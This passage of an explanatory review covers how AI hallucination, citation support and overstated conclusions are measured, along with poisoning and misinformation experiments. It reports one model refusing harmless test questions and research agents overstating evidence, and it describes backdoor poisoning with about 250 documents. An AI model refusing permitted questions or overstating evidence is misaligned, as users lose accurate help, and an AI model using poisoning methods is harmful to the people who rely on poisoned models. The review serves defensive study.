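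When the instructions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains there are unsurprising, since a model should do slightly better with two attempts than with one. A model could also gain a lot from the instructions alone. Telling Grok 4 about the penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check, about as much as the check achieved when the penalty was hidden.

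Higher penalties revealed that the models were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by responding "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

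The experiment compares scoring methods and is a poor guide to which company's model is best, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not try to equalise cost. They also concede that tests with unstated scoring are closer to real life, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose, for example, does not specify a nine-point penalty for errors. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still fail to recognise that an invented lift capacity is more dangerous than an invented acronym. Testing for that would require someone to set hidden penalties that varied with the harm a mistake could do.

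### Current results on AA-Omniscience

One widely followed test, *AA-Omniscience* by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), already penalises errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and science, with answers taken from academic and industry sources. The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the revised version of October 2026.

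Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. According to the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's current results page, it is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. The effort setting can change the rate a good deal. On the current results page,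 Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, the lowest of any model listed.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59 answers in 100 are false. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, gets 79 of every 100 questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12 wrong. The other 9 are partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, almost as high as that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 usually guesses when it lacks the right answer, but this happens on only about a fifth of the questions.

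Suppose a hypothetical cautious model gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong and abstains on 48. Its hallucination rate is 4%, or 2 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 9, it scores 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores −29. Their scores are equal at a penalty of 2.9. The more knowledgeable model is clearly better for a pub quiz, but the cautious one may be better for questions about drug interactions, so neither hallucination rate nor accuracy is enough to choose between them.

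Very small models have room for few facts, but they can get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a model with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), first with a hallucination rate of 1%. On the current page, a model of similar size is third, at 8%. OpenAI suggests a reason why declining may be easier for small models. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

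Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests change little as long as the main scoreboards reward guessing. AA-Omniscience partly meets their request, since it is now one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its inclusion seems to matter, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. But GPT-6.2 Astra took second place overall in November with a hallucination rate of 59%. A model that guesses can evidently still rank high when AA-Omniscience is only one test in nine and its penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

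### Right once and right every time

All of these scores are averages over single tries, but a user who asks the same thing twice may get two different answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this affects scores. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They put each question to each of 18 models six times, without tools. From the answers, they calculated the chance that a single try is right and the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, 16 tries in total.

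GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, with 97.8% of single tries right and 92.4% of groups fully consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries but consistent on only 63.0% of groups. The two models therefore differed by under 7 points on single tries, the usual measure, but by 29 points on consistency. A few of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer harmless questions, and counting its refusals and cut-off responses as correct would raise its consistency to 67.4%.

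Consistency has to be lower than single-try accuracy, because one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a group. If each answer independently had a 91.2% chance of being right, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass only about 23% of groups. It passed far more because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

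The check that Kalai and colleagues used compares two answers, so it can catch an error that changes from one try to the next, but not one that the model repeats. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors on the exam were repeated. Given four tries at each question, it was right at least once on 97.9% of questions and every time on 97.5%, so asking again would have revealed almost nothing. Grok 4's results on SimpleQA suggest that repeated errors also occur in recall, since about a third of its wrong answers passed the check.

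The exam's percentages do not apply to questions about health or climate. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture. Very few of the questions involve factual recall. The exam also has no comparable human score, because each person answered a question only once and saw only one question from each group. The method could still be used to test scientific recall, by putting each question in four forms and requiring the same correct answer every time. The score would be closer to what a person relying on the model needs to know.

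### Questions without an answer key

Harder questions still need an answer key. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge, each with an answer that its writer knew in advance. SimpleQA's question-writing rules would exclude the question of whether magnesium helps people sleep, because experts disagree on the answer and the next large trial could change it.

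As a partial solution, test makers could ask about the evidence itself. For example, Mah and Pitre rated the certainty of their figure for falling asleep as "low" in 2021, which is a short fact that can be checked. A model that recalled this rating would be better able to answer well. But recalling a published rating is easier than judging a trial that nobody has rated yet, and a test with a fixed answer key can measure only recall.

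The three labels of right, wrong and not attempted also fail to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. "I don't know" may mean that the model lacks a fact that others have, or that nobody has it. The user should look elsewhere only in the first case. Kalai and colleagues call their three-way division deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Basic facts about hedging are still missing. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not examine right answers for hedging, so nobody can tell from their data whether a hedge from any of these models is a useful warning.

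A grader with a short answer key may penalise a useful hedge. Suppose a tester used the abstract of Mah and Pitre's review to ask how much sooner older adults with insomnia fall asleep on magnesium. The reply "about 17 minutes" would match the key, but a grader could well mark "the trials are too small to give a reliable figure" as not attempted.

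## Tests of answers built on supplied or retrieved sources

A model with web search can look up the review in which Mah and Pitre rated their evidence "low", so it does not have to remember the rating. It may still miss the review, read too little of it or misreport it. To measure how often these errors happen, researchers give models documents or a search engine and compare the answers with the sources.

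### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps people sleep. The model first writes a search query, and the first possible error is a slanted query. For example, "magnesium sleep benefits" tends to bring up pages that favour magnesium.

The system next searches the sources. For a fixed collection, such as a set of medical guidelines, developers usually divide the documents into chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then fetches the chunks that best match the question, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes. The search may miss the best source, or return a chunk that reports a finding but leaves out the sentence limiting it to older adults.

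The system then ranks the results, and a poor ranking can put a weak source first. This matters especially for research agents, models that run many searches on their own and then write a long report. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites the DeepHalluBench test, in which agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly. Ten shops that copy one another's claim about magnesium could therefore outweigh one careful review.

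The highest-ranked text goes into the model's input, but it is often only a small part of each page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent must take another step to fetch a whole page. If it skips that step, its input won't include any caveats further down the page.

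While writing, the model can add facts from memory or state a finding too strongly. When it adds citations, it can choose a page that does not contain the claim. Some agents divide this work among several models, which creates another way for errors to enter. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the model that writes the report receives a plan, several one-page research notes and a list of verified web addresses. The plan usually has no citations, so a claim that starts there can reach the report without a source.

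### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have at least one supporting citation. The table shows both scores for a hypothetical answer with five claims and four citations.

| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2021 review, older adults with insomnia fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner on magnesium | Mah and Pitre | Yes |
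| In a 2025 German trial, insomnia scores fell slightly more with magnesium than with placebo | Schuster and colleagues | Yes |
| High doses can cause diarrhoea | Mah and Pitre | No |
| (same claim) | NCCIH | Yes |
| Glycinate works best | None | – |
| Most people should take it for eight weeks | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 60%. Removing the wrong citation for diarrhoea would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Deleting the last two claims as well would raise recall to 100%, even though the answer would still leave out the 55 participants and the low certainty rating.

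### Whether cited pages support the claims

SourceCheckup, a 2025 test, checked whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements in those answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. The article separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose.

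Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put 130 research questions to 14 models. They fetched the page behind each citation and had another language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the share of citations that supported their claims (in effect, citation precision) ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

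These figures may be somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so a page that supported only the last sentence would count as failing to support the others. Other tests have given higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues drew their questions from that set and one other. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The systems and grading rules differ too much to combine these numbers into one general rate.

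Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less reliable when the models could make more searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but a model with more material may also make more claims, or more detailed ones, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. A longer report can also contain more supported claims in total despite its lower precision. For example, a report with 100 citations at 50% precision has 50 supported citations, while a report with 10 citations at 80% precision has 8.

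### Answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding gives the model the document, so it doesn't test searching. Google DeepMind (2024) released it with 1,719 examples, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks but replaced the judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. A typical task gives the model a study of pregnancy outcomes and asks it to summarize the complications using only that study. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the response. It passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response properly addresses the request. The second condition stops a model from scoring well with vague answers.

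In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. A single unsupported claim fails a whole response, so the top score means that about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses failed, not that a quarter of its claims were unsupported. The tasks were chosen to need no expert knowledge or mathematics.

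The judges are a weak point of this test. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The humans considered about 79% of the responses grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often. Cheng and colleagues reasonably preferred these two judges because they were better at catching ungrounded responses. Still, with this much disagreement between judges and humans, a gap of a few points between two models' scores means little.

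### Summaries broader than the paper

A summary can contain no invented facts and still claim more than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a result as true of a whole category, without saying how many or which people it covered
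- put the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation when it contained such a conclusion and the original did not. In one abstract, for example, researchers wrote that a procedure for patients with severely restricted blood flow to a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary stated that the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option".

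The study's best-known figure, 73%, comes from one model and one prompt. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers asked LLaMA 3.3 70B to summarise the abstracts without introducing inaccuracies, 93 of its summaries had one, 73 more than the originals. The table shows the corresponding increase for each of four models, with and without the request for accuracy.

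| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

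The study also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. This is often reported as "nearly five times as likely", but odds differ from probability. If half of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, about 83% of the models' summaries would, or 1.7 times as many. The experts were also a more demanding comparison than press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

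*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a Utrecht University news item about the study, describes the 73% as "inaccurate conclusions". This is broader than the finding, because Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as their standard and did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. Their definition of overgeneralisation also treats small and serious changes alike. For example, a summary counts as overgeneralised if it says coffee "does not" increase a type of extra heartbeat when the abstract said "did not".

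All ten models are now old, and later studies of newer models have mixed results. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-4o hardly ever added a qualification that the paragraph did not support. GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 such qualifications per hundred words when revising the analysis of results, and it retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims across all types of paragraph. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, it still added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications. Two PhD students who checked a sample against the full papers found that the retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications were redundant.

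On that task, a request for accuracy made a newer model more cautious. By contrast, *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science. The rates for current models remain uncertain because these two studies tested revising a paragraph and rating sentences, not summarising papers as the 2025 test did.

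### Overstated conclusions in research reports

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines the main conclusions of long, cited reports by seven recent systems on four sets of questions. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A third model scored how far the conclusion went beyond this evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. Conclusions that scored 3 or more were counted as materially overstated.

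The share of overstated conclusions was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the question set. In one case, an agent had read about three techniques that each reduced the computing resources a model needed in particular settings. It concluded that together they would keep a very large model fast, although none of the evidence came from tests of the combination. A checker looking at one citation at a time could easily miss the overstatement, because each part of the claim has a source.

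These percentages are approximate, and the true rates could be a good deal lower. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and the researchers compared one person's scores with the judge's. That person agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings that a conclusion was materially overstated. Still, errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini.

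Agents seem to overstate conclusions partly because they do not open most of the documents they cite. On one question set, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that remained materially overstated.

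| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report from web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full texts only | 23% | 51% |
| With full texts and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem for both models. This makes sense because a model cannot report a limitation it has not been given, and may leave out one it has been given unless asked for it. The remedy takes more computing, since the full documents for Sonnet 5's reports averaged more than 300,000 tokens.

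Full texts are also not always available, and abstracts are a risky substitute. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to state the result more strongly than discuss
sections did, so even an accurate summary of such an abstract would overstate the paper's result.

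### Conflicting and retracted sources

When sources disagree, a good answer reports the disagreement and explains which side has better evidence. Research agents often fail to do this. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit called DeepTRACE, which found that agents gave one-sided answers to debated questions, and another 2026 study in which a single misleading document was enough to produce a false conclusion in the final report. One reason may be the preference for early and repeated evidence found in DeepHalluBench, since neither order nor repetition is a sign of quality. Models also make mistakes when judging evidence. In a test described in a later section, they scored 71% to 77% at deciding whether evidence supported a climate claim.

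ConflictScore, another method from 2026, labels each retrieved document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. This can expose an answer that hides a dispute. But Singha Roy and colleagues point out that every document might partly support a claim that leaves out conditions all the documents attach to it.

A source can also conflict with what the model learned in training, and the right response depends on the task. FACTS Grounding requires models to use only the supplied document, so a model that silently corrected a wrong date from memory would fail. In an ordinary conversation, users would want the correction, preferably with a note that the source has a different date.

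Retracted papers are a clear case where a model's own knowledge could help. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall gave three downloadable models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. News of the retractions had at least nine months to reach the models' training data. GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19. The models classified the other 82% to 88% as not retracted, and their answers often gave the reason that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction. Apparently they checked only that text and did not use anything they had learned about the paper.

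Models were much more likely to recognise a retraction when the paper was visibly labelled. Three papers in a comparison set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full texts recognised the retraction in eight of nine responses. Retrieval should therefore help if it finds the journal's current page, but do little if it finds an old copy without the label. Thelwall notes that chatbots with web access can check for retractions, but did not test whether they do so without being asked.

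Without a label, the models could not reliably identify bad research because they reported errors in too many articles. When Thelwall asked whether published articles contained clear errors of method, the models answered yes for most of the articles in every journal, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97%.

Superseded papers may be even harder to detect, because they usually aren't labeled. The 2021 magnesium review looks the same now as it did before the larger 2026 review appeared. A model has to search for newer reviews and compare the dates to notice that one exists.

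### How far retrieval reduces errors

Retrieval helps most when the model's only problem is a missing fact. FACTS Search, another test by Cheng and colleagues, has 1,884 short-answer questions and excludes any that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. With a search engine, the same model got 60.0% right and declined to answer 21.5%, which leaves about 18% wrong. This gain may be slightly overstated, since the model might have got a few right on a second try without searching, or understated, since some questions were chosen because earlier Gemini models had failed them even with search. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the time, 83.8%, and a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko later reported 85.56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

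The improvement is important because the theory of singletons predicts that a model will get these facts wrong from memory. However, it concerns questions with one stable answer, which mainly require finding the right page. Retrieval helps less with deciding what a body of research shows, because the model still has to choose among sources, draw only conclusions the evidence supports and cite pages that contain what it claims. The tests of 2025 and 2026 found frequent failures in each of these tasks.

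Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which experts preferred literature summaries by OpenScholar, a specialised model, to those by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. This is good evidence that the summaries are useful, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because an expert can prefer a summary without checking every citation.

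### Faithful and false

An answer with perfect citations can still be false. A chatbot that cited the NCCIH bulletin and repeated its wrong participant count for the finding about falling asleep would score 100% on both citation precision and recall. To catch the mistake, it would have to open the review itself.

The mistake in the bulletin is small and presumably accidental, but somebody can also write a false page on purpose, as happened with bixonimania, an invented disease that the next section describes. A test of whether an answer matches its source would also pass a faithful summary of such a page.

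## Experiments that put false information in front of models

To measure the effect of one particular falsehood, researchers have to plant it themselves and see whether a model repeats it, because tests of recall and citation use whatever false text already exists. They have planted falsehoods in training text, in web pages that a model can search, and in material that a user pastes into a conversation. The studies of training text and pasted material made controlled comparisons. The best-known case, which used an invented disease called bixonimania, had no controls, but it involved chatbots that the public was using at the time.

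### False text in the training data

Data poisoning worries medical researchers because developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues measured the risk. They replaced a tiny share of The Pile, a public collection of text, with articles containing false medical claims, then trained small language models on it from scratch. Clinicians judged whether the models' output could harm a patient, without knowing which models had been trained on the false articles.

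Replacing 0.001% of the training text with vaccine misinformation increased harmful output by 4.8% in a model with 4 billion parameters. The replaced text was 1 million of 100 billion tokens (word-pieces), or about 2,000 short articles. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing the same share increased harmful output by 7.2%, and replacing ten times that share increased it by 11.2%. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre whose researchers took part, describes the result as a "significantly greater risk of medical harm". The increases were statistically significant but modest, and a reader could easily take "significantly" to mean that they were large.

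The poisoned models also scored as well as the clean ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have no reason to suspect a problem. The benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, few of which touch on any particular planted claim.

Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the output instead. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. A program breaks an answer into claims of this form and flags any claim that has no match in the graph. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. That share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful passages were rarer there than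 in the test.

Such a check should be good at catching an invented disease, since the graph has no entry for it. It is less suited to a sentence like "magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia", where the error is in the word "proven". A graph that records only whether two things are related can't be used to correct an overstatement of the evidence.

### Share or number of documents

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% of the training data would be 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 articles of 500 tokens each. If the effect of false text depends on its share of the training data, large models are much harder to poison than small ones, because the same share of a larger training set is more text.

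Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, although the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training.

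However, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, rather than false facts. In their main experiments, the model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in its input and otherwise behaved normally. Hardly anything else in the training text involves the trigger, so there is almost nothing to contradict the poisoned documents. False claims about vaccines would appear alongside many accurate pages, and a bigger training set contains more of those pages. The constant number of poisoned documents may therefore not hold for well-known subjects. It seems more likely to hold for subjects that almost nobody has written about, such as an obscure drug, but the experiments did not test this.

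Someone with a copy of a trained model can also insert falsehoods without changing the training text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (October 2024) shows that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters can implant incorrect biomedical facts. The researchers confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The risk applies mainly to models downloaded from third parties, and here too a general benchmark would probably miss the change.

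### An invented disease on the open web

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, she and her team made up bixonimania, a skin condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They wrote about it on the blogging site Medium and then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, a server that publishes studies without peer review.

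Anyone who read the papers should have seen that they were fake. The name of the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), lists Tippet, Thurberg and Deep as his co-authors. It reports 92% accuracy in detecting the disease but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and it cites a Medium post with the label "Fictional Reference". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), has the same authors except Tippet and describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals". It names the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation", after a villain in *The Simpsons*, as its funder.

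A specialist would also have noticed the scientific errors. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range from green to red. The second paper reports results for skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes blog posts about bixonimania on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the disease as real |
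| 15 April 2024 | The team submits the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears online |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* mentions the disease as real |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes an article about the hoax |
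| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

*Nature*'s reporter, Chris Stokel-Walker, collected the chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The search service Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026). The same figure is in the abstract of the first preprint.

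Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she listed symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

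A patient who asked one short question about pink eyelids was therefore unlikely to hear of the disease, but the risk was greater for someone who kept asking. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most people recover after wearing filtering glasses for two weeks. Someone with a real eye infection who believed this might delay treatment.

### Web search or training

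Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through training data. She points to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages is a major source of training text, and she had not expected preprints to have so much influence. But the dates suggest that the first answers came from web search. Copilot and Gemini described the disease two days before the team submitted the first preprint and 13 days before anyone could read it online. Only the team's blog posts, about a month old, were available then. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so posts that recent were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. A web search for the disease's name, which nobody had used before, would return little except the team's posts.

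The evidence that a chatbot drew on the team's own text is weaker for Copilot than for Gemini. Everything in Copilot's sentence could have come from a question that named the disease, and a model may go along with a false premise. Gemini's sentence gives blue light as the cause, which is hard to guess from the disease's name, although a question that mentioned blue light would have supplied it. The evidence is strongest for Perplexity, because a model is unlikely to produce its figure of one in 90,000 by chance.

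How false information reaches a model matters because the remedies differ. Filtering training data would not have stopped a chatbot from finding a blog post in a search, but a developer could have the system treat a disease as doubtful when every page about it comes from a blog or an unreviewed paper. False information also reaches users much faster through search, where a planted page can influence an answer within weeks, than through training data. Networks of websites that spread state propaganda may exploit the same weakness on a far larger scale, as the later section on audits of public chatbots describes.

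### From the preprints to a medical journal

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In a passage on screen time, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and say research on its mechanism is under way.

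The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors no longer had confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work because three references were irrelevant, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The authors disagree with the decision. Their paper mentions bixonimania in only one sentence, and none of their measurements depend on it. Still, anyone who had read either preprint would have seen that the disease was a joke. The notice doesn't explain how the reference got into the paper, so the case doesn't prove that a chatbot supplied it.

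Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease more credible to language models, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible for a system that ranks journals above blogs, but she does not compare answers from before and after the paper appeared.

In March 2026, after the chatbots had had almost two years to improve, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe, accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but a user could still get a false answer depending on the day they asked.

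After *Nature*'s article appeared, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. Those answers reveal little about the models' judgement, because a search now finds news stories that explain the hoax. Preprints.org also withdrew the second preprint only after the article. The replacement notice, *Withdrawn*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content" and still carries the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. A false disease that no journalist had written about might still be online, with nothing to contradict it.

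### The missing controls

One clear case is enough to prove that a leading chatbot can present a falsehood from a handful of web pages as medical fact, but not to show how often this happens. The published accounts quote a few striking answers but don't give the total number of questions asked, so nobody can tell how many answers rejected the disease or ignored it.

The team also had no second invented disease that it kept offline for comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of the planted pages from a model's tendency to describe any disease a user names. A controlled version might start with 40 invented diseases. The researchers would publish pages about 20 of them, chosen at random, then ask each chatbot about all 40, with web search switched on and off. A difference between the published and unpublished diseases would be the effect of the pages, and the results with search switched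 off would help to show whether the pages reached the model through search or through its training data. The experiment would also put 20 more false diseases on the web, and the *Cureus* paper is a good reason to hesitate before doing that.

### False advice in the user's own text

A model's input can also contain a false statement, for example when a doctor pastes in a hospital note with a mistake. Omar and colleagues studied this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, using 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Some press accounts give smaller numbers, such as the nine models and just over one million prompts in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026).

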